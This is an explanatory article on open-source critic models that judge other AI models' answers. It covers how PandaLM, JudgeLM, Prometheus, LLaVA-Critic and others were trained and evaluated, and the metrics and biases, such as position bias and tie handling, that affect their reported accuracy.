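# Open-source critic models that judge and explain AI outputs, and whether one general judge can do every evaluation task

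## What critic models are and how they are tested

A critic model is a language model trained to evaluate other models' answers and give reasons for each decision. The ones discussed here are open, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model. They began to appear in 2023 because chat assistants were hard to grade automatically. Open-ended questions have no single right answer for a program to check against. PandaLM (2023) evaluates text, and LLaVA-Critic (2024) also evaluates answers about images.

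One training example for LLaVA-Critic (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains a photograph of a small train, the question "What are the specifics visible in the image?" and two answers. Answer A describes a train with six cars on a track near some potted plants. Answer B describes four red cars and the same plants. The critic learns to choose B because the train has four cars, not six.

A judge is any model used to evaluate another model's output, whether or not it was trained for that. A critic model is a judge that has been trained further (fine-tuned) on examples of evaluation. The choice of B is the verdict, and the remark about the number of cars is part of the explanation. The criterion is the quality being judged, here mostly accuracy. A prompt can name a different criterion, such as concision, which may make the other answer better.

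Some judges also use a reference answer, a good answer to the same question that serves as a standard. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains its critic to write its own reference answers. In one training record, the task is to give an example of qualitative data. The two answers are "customer feedback" and "a customer review", the verdict is a tie, and the reference answer is an interview transcript.

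In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses between two answers or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a score. Xiong and colleagues' example includes both formats. Scored alone, the four-car answer gets 85, and the explanation includes a mistake in the answer, which describes the train as traveling when it is standing still. The pairwise explanation omits this mistake, which can't distinguish the two answers because both make it.

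Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that when a judge compares models' answers in pairs, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring needs only one call per answer, but scores can miss small differences and may shift if the judge model changes.

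### Prompting a chat model or training a critic

The simplest way to get a judge is to prompt a strong chat model, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4, without any training. The alternative is to fine-tune an open model. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to collect questions, answers and evaluations, write a prompt template for the chosen format, and train the model to produce the evaluation.

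Either route can produce a general-purpose judge, which handles many evaluation tasks. A specialist judge handles one field, criterion or format. A model of fixed size has the capacity to do every evaluation task well if it can represent a function that does so. Whether it has that capacity is a separate question from how it was trained.

The early papers gave cost as one reason to train a critic instead of prompting a stronger model. Xiong and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4o for feedback over three rounds of training another model would have cost about $690. They call their own critic free, but that leaves out the hardware to run it. Cost is a weaker argument now. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paid roughly a tenth of a cent per comparison for two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users who don't need explanations can pay even less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in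 *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that models that return only a probability for each answer were 37 times cheaper as judges than current chat models.

Privacy and stability have remained stronger reasons to use an open-source critic. A hospital or law firm can run a downloaded critic without sending its documents to anyone. The downloaded parameters also stay the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it offers through an API (a paid connection to its servers). Wang and colleagues complained that companies do not publish full records of such changes. Xiong and colleagues had to use a different version of GPT-4 for one benchmark because the original was no longer available. Neither group measured how much verdicts change between versions, so the size of the problem is unclear.

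### How developers train a critic

Nearly all critics start with supervised fine-tuning. The developer shows the model a prompt followed by the desired output and adjusts the parameters to make that output more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss falls from 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 to 0.11 at *p* = 0.9. Xiong and colleagues apply this loss to both the verdict and the explanation. A verdict may be one token long and an explanation a hundred, so most of the training signal can come from the wording of the explanation.

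Paying people to write the desired outputs is expensive. In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, writes them and the smaller model learns to imitate it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the teacher. Xiong and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o, though people made some of the pairwise verdicts and GPT-4o supplied only the reasons for those.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two outputs for the same prompt, a better one *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀, and minimizes

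−log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The loss falls as the better output gains probability relative to the worse one. DPO turns up in this field in two roles that are easy to confuse. To train a critic, the two outputs are judgments, for instance one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. To train a chat model with a critic's help, they are ordinary answers, and the critic decides which is better.

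Reinforcement learning can train a judge without example outputs to imitate. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, a program compares the verdict with a known label, and training makes outputs with correct verdicts more likely. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), lists several judges trained this way. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a poor argument that reaches the correct verdict gets the same reward as a good one.

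All of these methods can update every parameter or only a few. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the base model fixed and trains small matrices added alongside its large ones. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 adds one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training fewer parameters can reduce quality. Wang and colleagues trained five chat models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and their critic favored full fine-tuning for all five. For LLaMA-7B, full fine-tuning won 48 comparisons, lost 28 and tied 94.

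### Accuracy, correlation and rank order

A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the labels, and it can change a good deal depending on how ties are treated. Suppose people compare ten pairs of answers, choose a winner in eight and call two tied. A judge agrees with them on six of the eight and picks a winner in both tied pairs. Its accuracy is 60% (6 of 10) if the tied pairs are counted and 75% (6 of 8) if they are dropped. Some researchers also drop the pairs that the judge called tied. If one of the judge's two misses among the eight was such a pair, its accuracy rises to 86% (6 of 7).

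Measured agreement between judges depends heavily on whether ties are counted. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time with ties and 85% without, while two human experts agreed with each other 63% and 81% of the time. On different data, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic agreed with people 59.6% of the time with ties and 72.2% without. Random guessing gives about 33% with ties and 50% without.

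Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 prompted judges and warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that drop, because 85% agreement on two equally common outcomes gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest is probably due to ties, which their 85% figure excludes but their kappa seems to include. With three equally common outcomes, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, almost the same as GPT-4's 2023 result with ties counted.

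For scores, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and around 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose people give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and a judge gives them 6, 5, 8 and 7. The correlation is 0.6. A second judge that gives 5, 6, 7 and 8 has a correlation of 1, although it rates the worst answer three points too high. The measure is therefore unreliable when the scores themselves matter, such as when every answer below 5 will be rejected.

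Kendall's tau measures only how well two rankings agree on order. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The first judge above gets four of six pairs right and two wrong, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Researchers often use tau on rankings of models instead of single answers. Xiong and colleagues turned wins and losses into a rating for each model and found a tau of 0.763 between the small LLaVA-Critic's ranking and the human one. Ignoring ties, this means the judge put about 88% of model pairs in the same order as the human ranking, although it was right on only 72% of single comparisons. Errors on single answers partly cancel out over many answers, so a judge can be good enough to rank models but still be unreliable on any one answer.

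### Asking twice with the answers swapped

Suppose a judge compares a right and a wrong answer to the question of whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. If it picks whichever answer comes first, even after the two are swapped, its verdict depends on position rather than content. This is called position bias, and swapping the answers is the standard test for it. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a stable judge should reverse its choice between A and B after a swap and leave ties unchanged. The eight judges in that study failed to do so on an average of 31.4% of comparisons.

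Studies disagree on how serious the bias is today. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that when the order of the two answers was swapped, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases and an early Claude model in 24%. Lukassen and colleagues report that chat models of 2026 hardly change their verdicts after a swap. But in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one set of long texts.

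Much of the disagreement probably comes from the pairs of answers tested. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found inconsistency mostly where the two texts were close in quality. Soumik measured almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but used identical answers, where "tie" is the obvious reply. Even the 2023 judges passed that test. On real answers from MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the same Gemini model clearly favored one position, choosing it about 62% of the time. It also gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the test. Repeating a question in the same order therefore can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time.

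Researchers also treat contradictory verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues count them as ties, as do Wang and colleagues when they test their critic. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts them as errors, because each of its pairs has one correct and one incorrect answer. Accuracy figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

### What the labels stand for

All of these measures compare a judge's outputs with reference labels, which often come from another model. Huang and colleagues list who labeled the test sets of four early text critics: people for PandaLM and Auto-J, and GPT-4 for JudgeLM and Prometheus. On its own test set, Prometheus reaches a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's original scores, while a later version of GPT-4 reaches only 0.74. This shows that Prometheus is better at predicting the scores GPT-4 gave when the test set was built, but not that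 it is the better judge.

The small version of LLaVA-Critic correlates at 0.732 with GPT-4o's scores and at 0.314 with human scores. The two figures come from different test data, so they are not directly comparable. On the data with human scores, GPT-4o itself reached only 0.439, so a critic that copied it perfectly would have reached the same figure.

The first of those two test sets is in-domain, meaning that Xiong and colleagues built it from the same kinds of task and prompt that the critic had trained on. The second is out-of-domain, with tasks and prompts that were new to the critic. Data can be out-of-domain in subject (law instead of small talk), format (scores instead of pairs) or source (answers from models absent from the training data), and a critic may handle one of these changes but not another. Huang and colleagues note that developers who reported results on a par with GPT-3.5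 or GPT-4 had tested their critics mostly in-domain.

Human preference is also an imperfect standard for testing judges. Tan and colleagues argue that hurried annotators favor answers that sound plausible or are longer, and that this gets worse as questions get harder. Their benchmark, JudgeBench, therefore uses 350 pairs of answers from mathematics, coding and similar fields in which the correct answer is known. Norman and colleagues tested the same judges against both kinds of label and found that two judges with similar agreement with human preferences differed widely on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% and GPT-4o 83.2% against human preferences on MT-Bench, excluding ties, but they scored 96.4% and 66.7% on JudgeBench.

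## How PandaLM and other text critics were trained

Wang and colleagues built PandaLM to choose training settings for other models. In early 2023 many developers made chat assistants by fine-tuning open language models on instructions paired with good answers. Most copied the settings of Alpaca, which a Stanford project had made this way from Meta's LLaMA. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Settings that suit LLaMA may not suit another model. To find the best ones, a developer has to train many versions of the model and compare their answers, which is slow and expensive with human judges.

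### PandaLM's training data

The instructions in PandaLM's training data came from Alpaca's set of 52,000. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of about 7 billion parameters (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia) on the same data with Alpaca's settings, then used them to answer the instructions. They gave GPT-3.5 an instruction with two of the answers and asked for a verdict, a short reason and a reference answer. They asked it to consider correctness, clarity, concision, completeness, formality and whether the answer followed the instruction.

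GPT-3.5 was a cheap source of training labels, but its verdicts sometimes depended on the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped every sample for which swapping the answers produced a conflicting verdict. They also used hand-written rules to remove invalid evaluations. This left 300,000 samples, or nearly six for each Alpaca instruction.

The swap filter catches only verdicts that change when the two answers switch places. If GPT-3.5 picks a confident wrong answer in both orders, the sample stays and PandaLM learns the wrong verdict. The filter probably also removed many pairs of similar quality, leaving PandaLM with fewer of the hardest decisions to train on, because judges' verdicts are most often inconsistent on those pairs.

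Here is the training record about qualitative data in full, in the order in which the model processes it.

| Part | Supplied by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Alpaca | Find an example of the given kind of data |
| Input | Alpaca | Qualitative data |
| Answer 1 | One tuned model | An example of qualitative data is customer feedback. |
| Answer 2 | Another tuned model | An example of qualitative data is a customer review. |
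| Verdict | GPT-3.5 | Tie |
| Reason | GPT-3.5 | Both responses are correct and provide similar examples of qualitative data. |
| Reference answer | GPT-3.5 | An example of qualitative data is an interview transcript. |

PandaLM gets the instruction, input and answers and learns to write a verdict, such as "Tie", then a reason, then a reference answer. A language model writes from left to right, so the reason and reference answer can't influence the verdict. Both may still have helped during training, because PandaLM did worse when Wang and colleagues left them out of the data.

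Putting the verdict first lets a user who doesn't need reasons stop there. It may also suit weak judges. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which used judges' outputs to train other models, this order gave the best results in 12 of 16 settings. This may be because a weak judge that starts with a mistaken critique then gives a verdict to match it.

Wang and colleagues trained PandaLM by ordinary supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA with the next-token loss, for two epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Each of eight GPUs processed two records at a time and accumulated gradients over eight batches before an update. Each update therefore used 128 records, and the two epochs took about 4,700 updates. Inputs were cut off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, so the training included no complete pairs of long answers.

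### PandaLM's human test

For the test, Wang and colleagues took instructions from the human evaluation set of an earlier project, Self-Instruct, and answers from the same five tuned models. Three annotators from a labeling company independently marked which answer was better. The researchers started with about 2,500 pairs and kept 999 after removing those on which the annotators disagreed strongly. The annotators preferred the first answer in 422 of these pairs and the second in 472, and called 105 ties.

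PandaLM-7B agreed with the human label on 59.3% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 63.0% and GPT-4 on 66.5%. PandaLM-70B, a larger version based on Llama 2, reached 66.9%. A judge that always chose the second answer would have scored 47.2%.

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe PandaLM-7B as "comparable" to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and write that PandaLM-70B surpasses both. "Comparable" is generous, because PandaLM-7B got 37 fewer pairs right than GPT-3.5 and 72 fewer than GPT-4. PandaLM-70B got only four more pairs right than GPT-4, which could easily be chance. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) count only 252 different instructions behind the 999 pairs, so there is less independent evidence here than the number of pairs suggests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also far behind current models, so matching them is no longer much evidence of a judge's quality.

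PandaLM-70B seems to have a clearer lead over GPT-4 on F1 (0.69 against 0.62), but the two scores probably average over wins, losses and ties in different ways. F1 combines how often a judge's verdicts of each kind are right with its recall, the share of cases of that kind it finds. PandaLM-70B's recall equals its accuracy, as it must if each kind of verdict is weighted by its frequency. GPT-4's recall differs from its accuracy, so its average must use other weights.

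Ties had a large effect on the accuracies, because a verdict that changed when the responses were swapped counted as a tie. Wang and colleagues counted 330 ties for GPT-4 and 297 for PandaLM-7B, compared with 105 for people. At least 225 of GPT-4's 335 errors were therefore ties on pairs where people had chosen a winner. The test partly measures how readily a judge picks a winner, and GPT-4 would probably have scored higher if forced to choose.

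Removing the disputed pairs made the test easier. Wang and colleagues say those pairs required extra knowledge or hard-to-find information, so a judge is likely to get them wrong too. They had good reason to remove them, because a label that three people dispute is a poor standard. But the accuracies then apply only to fairly clear cases, and every judge still got about a third or more of those wrong. Because Wang and colleagues removed pairs to keep agreement among the annotators above 0.85, the high kappa of 0.85 to 0.88 doesn't show how well people agree on such answers in general.

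PandaLM-7B was much better at ranking models than at judging single pairs of responses. In nine of the ten possible matchups between the five tuned models, PandaLM gave more wins to the model that people preferred. The exception was Bloom against Pythia, where people were almost evenly split, 47 to 49.

### Choosing hyperparameters

Searching for hyperparameters requires ranking the candidates. For each of the five base models, Wang and colleagues tried one to five epochs, four learning rates, two optimizers (rules for turning the loss into parameter updates) and two schedules for lowering the learning rate, which makes 80 configurations. They split the 80 into four blocks of 20, found the best in each block by successive comparisons, and then compared the four winners. This knockout needs only 79 comparisons per base model, while comparing every pair of configurations would take 3,160. PandaLM-7B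 judged each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order.

On 170 instructions, people then compared the chosen versions with versions that used Alpaca's settings. Averaged over the five base models, PandaLM's choice won on 79.8 instructions, lost on 25.2 and tied on 65. PandaLM's choices also came out ahead when GPT-4 was the judge, but by a smaller margin, with 47.0 wins and 26.2 losses.

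This is the best evidence that PandaLM was useful, because the final judgments came from people, but it doesn't show that PandaLM found the best of the 80 configurations or that another judge would have chosen worse. Alpaca's settings may also have been easy to beat on models other than LLaMA. For Bloom, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, PandaLM picked a different optimizer from Alpaca's.

Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning improved much less. The average rose by 1.5 points for LLaMA and 1 point for Pythia, barely changed for OPT, and fell slightly for Bloom and Cerebras-GPT. Yet people preferred the new Cerebras-GPT by 88 to 25. The search probably improved the models' writing more than their knowledge.

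### JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus

Three other text critics appeared in October 2023, all with GPT-4 as the teacher. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) had GPT-4 score both answers instead of just naming a winner. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. One example question asks how many albums the band Rosslyn Mountain Boys would have produced if they had made two more than their actual two. JudgeLM gives 10 to the answer "4" and 1 to an answer that breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". Older metrics that count words shared with the reference answer give the unfinished sentence a higher score, because the reference starts with the same words.

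The training set has 100,000 examples with answers from 11 models, and cost about $4,000. To reduce position bias, Zhu and colleagues added copies of the examples with the answers in reverse order and the scores reordered to match. In an experiment with 3,500 examples, this raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped from 73.5% to 78.9%. Agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed, rising from 75.9% to 76.5%.

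Zhu and colleagues also found that their critic depended on the format of its training prompts. After training without reference answers, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs. Agreement fell to 73.1% when they then supplied reference answers, which should make judging easier. Training on a mix of prompts with and without references raised agreement to about 80% with references and 77% without.

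For JudgeLM, the size of the base model mattered more than the amount of training data. A 33-billion-parameter version trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of pairs, while a 7-billion-parameter version trained on all 100,000 agreed on 83.7%. The larger models also matched human judgments more often. On PandaLM's human-labeled test set, accuracy rose from 65.1% at 7 billion parameters to 75.2% at 33 billion.

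That top score is well above GPT-4's score of 66.5%, even though GPT-4 was JudgeLM's teacher. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned critic can outperform its teacher on a specific task. Ties may explain part of the gap, since GPT-4 gave far too many on this test and JudgeLM gives one only when its two scores are equal.

JudgeLM, like PandaLM, gives its verdict before its reasons, so users can skip the reasons to save time. Doing so cut the time to judge 5,000 pairs on one GPU from 6 hours and 40 minutes to 24 minutes. Putting the reasons first changed agreement with GPT-4 by only a third of a percentage point.

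Li, Sun and colleagues trained Auto-J, a critic that can both compare two answers and score a single one. They sorted users' requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning, and wrote 332 criteria for them. They gave GPT-4 the relevant criteria when it compared answers for the training set, but Auto-J doesn't get them in its prompt. Early versions that received the criteria tended to paraphrase them instead of judging the answers. Auto-J therefore has to learn from examples which qualities matter for each kind of request. Users don't have to write criteria, but they also have no list in the prompt to edit if they want a different standard.

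For comparisons, Li, Sun and colleagues mostly used public datasets in which people had already chosen the better answer. They discarded every GPT-4 judgment that disagreed with the human choice. This filter is stricter than PandaLM's, which removed inconsistent verdicts but could not detect consistent mistakes. The filtering left only 3,436 comparisons, to which they added 960 evaluations of single answers.

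On Auto-J's own test of 1,392 pairs, Auto-J agreed with people about 55% of the time, PandaLM 39% and GPT-4 62%. Contradictory verdicts counted as errors, so these figures are lower than they would be under PandaLM's rule. Auto-J also had an advantage because it was trained on the same 58 scenarios that the test covers. But it also beat PandaLM on JudgeLM's test, by 74.9% to 68.6%, after training on about one seventieth as many examples. Better data may be part of the reason, but Auto-J also started from a newer and larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

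In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach to criteria and put them in the prompt. Every item comes with a rubric that describes the quality to judge and what an answer needs to earn each score from 1 to 5. A rubric might cover whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and, for each instruction, five answers with feedback, one for every score. This produced 100,000 examples, with 20,000 at each score, so the critic couldn't do well by always guessing the most common score.

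In this method, the score is chosen before the answer is written. For example, GPT-4 wrote an answer meant to deserve a 2, and the label stayed 2 even if the answer turned out better than intended. This helps explain why Prometheus predicts the original scores better than GPT-4 does when GPT-4 grades the same answers afresh. Prometheus was trained on thousands of answers that GPT-4 made mediocre on purpose, and it learned to recognize them.

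Prometheus also receives a reference answer before it judges, whereas PandaLM writes one afterwards. On rubrics absent from the training data, scores from the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus had a correlation of 0.85 with the original scores. The correlation dropped to 0.63 without reference answers and to 0.75 without rubrics. Kim and colleagues argue that a critic with a good answer to compare against doesn't have to solve the problem itself. However, somebody has to write a good answer to every question.

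Scores from the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4. But this test had only 45 items and no mathematics or coding. The idea of a separate standard for each item is still in use. For example, *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer critic built around it.

### Open text critics in 2025 and 2026

More recent developers train critics with preference optimization on large mixtures of data instead of having them imitate one teacher. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that supervised fine-tuning is limited because it shows a model only correct judgments. They trained their SFR-Judge critics, which have 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, on 680,000 pairs of better and worse outputs. The data cover scoring, comparison and yes-or-no classification, with a written rubric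 for each dataset.

To make the pairs, the teacher model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote 20 judgments for each prompt. Judgments whose verdict matched the dataset's label became the better outputs, and the others became the worse ones. The teacher therefore supplies the reasoning, while the labels determine which verdict is right. A prompt yields no pair if all 20 verdicts are correct or all are wrong. This method therefore trains only on prompts where the teacher gave both right and wrong verdicts, whereas PandaLM's filter removed cases where its own teacher's verdict changed with the order of the responses.

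About 70% of the pairs contain a critique and a verdict. Another 15% contain only the verdict, so that the wording of the critique can't dominate the training signal. In the remaining 15%, the critic has to reconstruct the original answer from an evaluation of it. The training loss adds an ordinary fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which can fall even if both outputs become less likely. The extra term pushes up the probability of the better output.

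On seven comparison benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge averaged 80.9% and the largest version 84.3%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4o and 65.6% for Auto-J. On six of the seven, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran the judges with the answers in both orders and reported the better run, which makes the averages somewhat optimistic. GPT-4o is also a dated baseline. The gain over Auto-J is more informative, though it reflects better base models as well as better training.

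*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a similar critic, based on Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers produced wrong judgments differently. They began with 577,000 items from 16 public datasets. For each item, they prompted a model to argue for the correct verdict and for an incorrect one. If the correct score was 2, for instance, the incorrect one was 4 or 5. This gives a contrasting pair for every item, even one that a teacher model would always judge correctly. But the reasons in the better output are also written to defend a verdict chosen in advance, so they may not be the reasons that would lead a judge to that verdict.

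Sometimes the model wrote a judgment that didn't support the verdict it had been given. A check found this mismatch in 23.7% of the incorrect judgments and 0.8% of the correct ones, and the developers removed the mismatched judgments from the correct set. They also tested each dataset separately before including it. The final training run took 16 hours on eight GPUs. It raised the average score over three types of evaluation task from 0.660 for the base model to 0.756. This is slightly above the 0.749 of the smallest SFR-Judge, whose training used wrong judgments produced in a rather different way.

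Other developers pair a critic's output with a stronger model's and treat the stronger model's as better. In *FairJudge* (2026), the worse output comes from the current critic or a weaker one. This method needs no labeled data, but it has the same weakness as distillation, because the stronger model's judgment counts as better even when it is wrong. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the model instead generates its own contrasting judgments for DPO.

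Some recent critics also use reinforcement learning. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) combines a broad mixture of evaluation tasks with written reasoning and rewards for verdicts that a program can check. It also uses rejection sampling, in which a model generates several outputs and the developer keeps only the good ones. The paper lists the computation this requires as a limitation. *Think-J* (2025) starts from preference data that contain verdicts but no reasoning, and uses either DPO or reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning the judge writes before its verdict.

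*JURIST* (2026) applies several of these methods to small models that judge computer code. One is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the judge writes 16 judgments of the same input and training favors those that earn more reward than the rest of the group. If the reward depends only on the verdict, 16 right verdicts or 16 wrong ones all earn the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from them. It therefore learns most from cases it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, much as SFR-Judge learns most from cases its teacher gets right in only some of 20 attempts.

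## How LLaVA-Critic was trained to judge answers about images

A critic that judges answers about images has to check them against the picture, while a text critic needs only the question, the answers and what it learned in training. In the toy-train example from LLaVA-Critic's training data, both answers are fluent and relevant, and only the picture shows whether the train has four cars or six. LLaVA-Critic takes the picture itself as input. A text-only judge can work from another model's description of the picture, but it can't correct a mistake in the description or check anything the description leaves out.

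A judge that is given the picture may not use it to reach a verdict. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that adding the image raised judges' accuracy by less than 3% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human judgments, and by less than 5% on *VL-RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of answer pairs. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer even when it contradicted the picture, including on questions they could answer correctly themselves.

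A more direct test is to edit the picture and leave the text alone. If the photograph were changed to show a train with six cars, the verdict should move from the four-car answer to the six-car one. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) warns that if the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the image or may have failed to detect the change. *MJ1* (2026) presents a judge designed to rely more on the image. The judge lists observations from each picture, checks the claims in each answer against that list, and then gives a score.

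### Prometheus-Vision

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) adapted the Prometheus method to images in *Prometheus-Vision*, several months before LLaVA-Critic appeared. They used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to expand 50 handwritten rubrics to 15,000 for 5,000 images, and then to write the instructions, answers and feedback for 150,000 examples. One rubric tests whether an answer recognizes a picture of the Mona Lisa with a dachshund's head as a parody and compares it sensibly with the original.

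Prometheus-Vision writes its feedback before the score, so the feedback can influence the score. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about images, the 13-billion-parameter version's scores had a correlation of 0.786 with GPT-4V's and 0.639 with human scores. The human figure comes from only 15 items. Agreement with people was weaker on a benchmark with many charts and diagrams, which were rare in the training data. In a separate comparison by Lee and colleagues, people judged Prometheus-Vision's feedback to be at least as good as GPT-4V's in 58% of 135 cases.

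Prometheus-Vision can score only one answer at a time. When Xiong and colleagues tested it later, it couldn't follow a prompt to compare two.

### 113,000 judgments on 46,000 images

Xiong and colleagues wanted a critic that could do both and follow many different evaluation prompts. About two thirds of their data, 72,782 samples, are scores for single answers. The questions came from eight public datasets, which include medical images and pictures full of text, and 12 existing models wrote most of the answers. The researchers took the evaluation prompts from seven benchmarks that already used GPT models as judges. Some of these prompts were meant for a text-only GPT-4, so the researchers reworded them to direct attention to the picture. GPT-4o then wrote a score and an explanation for each answer, and a reference answer where the prompt called for one.

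The other 40,100 samples are comparisons, and their verdicts came from existing datasets.

| Source | Pairs | Origin of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 20,000 | GPT-4V's average ratings of the two answers differ by more than 0.6 |
| VLFeedback, ties | 5,000 | GPT-4V gave both answers the same ratings on three qualities |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | People chose the better answer |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | People corrected a model's answer, and the corrected version wins |

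People supplied about 38% of the pairwise verdicts used to train LLaVA-Critic. The pairs from VLFeedback are either clearly unequal or exactly tied, so they include few close decisions.

GPT-4o wrote the reasons for the comparisons after the verdicts were made. If an annotator picked the worse answer by mistake, GPT-4o still had to argue for that choice, and the critic then learned to produce similar arguments. Even when the verdict is right, the reasons may not be the annotator's. A person may have chosen an answer because it was shorter, while GPT-4o praises its accuracy. Auto-J's developers reduced this problem by discarding pairs on which GPT-4's verdict differed from the human one. In LLaVA-Critic's pointwise data, the score and the explanation at least come from the same model and the same evaluation.

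### The toy train as training data

For pointwise scoring, the critic receives the photograph, the question and the answer that mentions four red cars. Under the prompt's instructions, it must write a few lines of explanation and then rate how correct and complete the description is from 0 to 100, without letting one attribute dominate. The target explanation lists the mistake about the train's motion and two details the answer could have mentioned, a building and a wooden fence. The target score is 85, but the prompt has no rule for turning these faults into a number, so the critic has to learn from thousands of other examples how severely GPT-4o marks them.

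For pairwise comparison, the critic receives both answers and a prompt that asks it to be fair, choose the better one and give specific reasons. The target output lists the number of cars and the lack of repetition as strengths of B. The point about repetition is reasonable because A mentions the track twice. As in PandaLM, the verdict comes before the reasons, so the reasons cannot affect it. LLaVA-Critic learns both this order and the reverse, and the prompt determines which one it follows.

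Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model. They made one pass through the data, in about 3,500 updates of 32 samples each, at a learning rate one tenth of PandaLM's. The smaller model kept most of its general ability. It did slightly better on four of five visual chat benchmarks, but its score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, fell from 61.7 to 58.9.

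### Agreement with GPT-4o and with people

The first test used 14,174 answers from 13 models, with prompts like those in training. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's correlation with GPT-4o's scores from 0.364 to 0.732, and the 72-billion-parameter model's from 0.634 to 0.754. Part of the smaller model's gain came from using more of the scale. Before training it often gave the same score, such as 6 on a hallucination benchmark, and scores that hardly vary can't follow GPT-4o's closely.

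Training almost removed the differences between base models on this test. An older 8-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-NeXT, went from 0.273 to 0.713, close to the result for a model nine times its size. More data also had little effect, because a version of the 7-billion-parameter critic trained on 53,000 samples had already reached 0.712. Learning to score like GPT-4o under familiar prompts does not seem to require a very large model or all of the data.

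The second test, MLLM-as-a-Judge, has human scores and prompts that were new to the critic. Correlation with the human scores rose from 0.151 to 0.314 for the smaller model and from 0.287 to 0.393 for the larger one, while GPT-4o reached 0.439. Model size mattered more on this test. The larger critic's advantage was greatest on some kinds of images containing text. On one set of questions about text in images, its correlation was 0.559, against 0.378 for the smaller critic. The smaller critic did slightly better on ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset.

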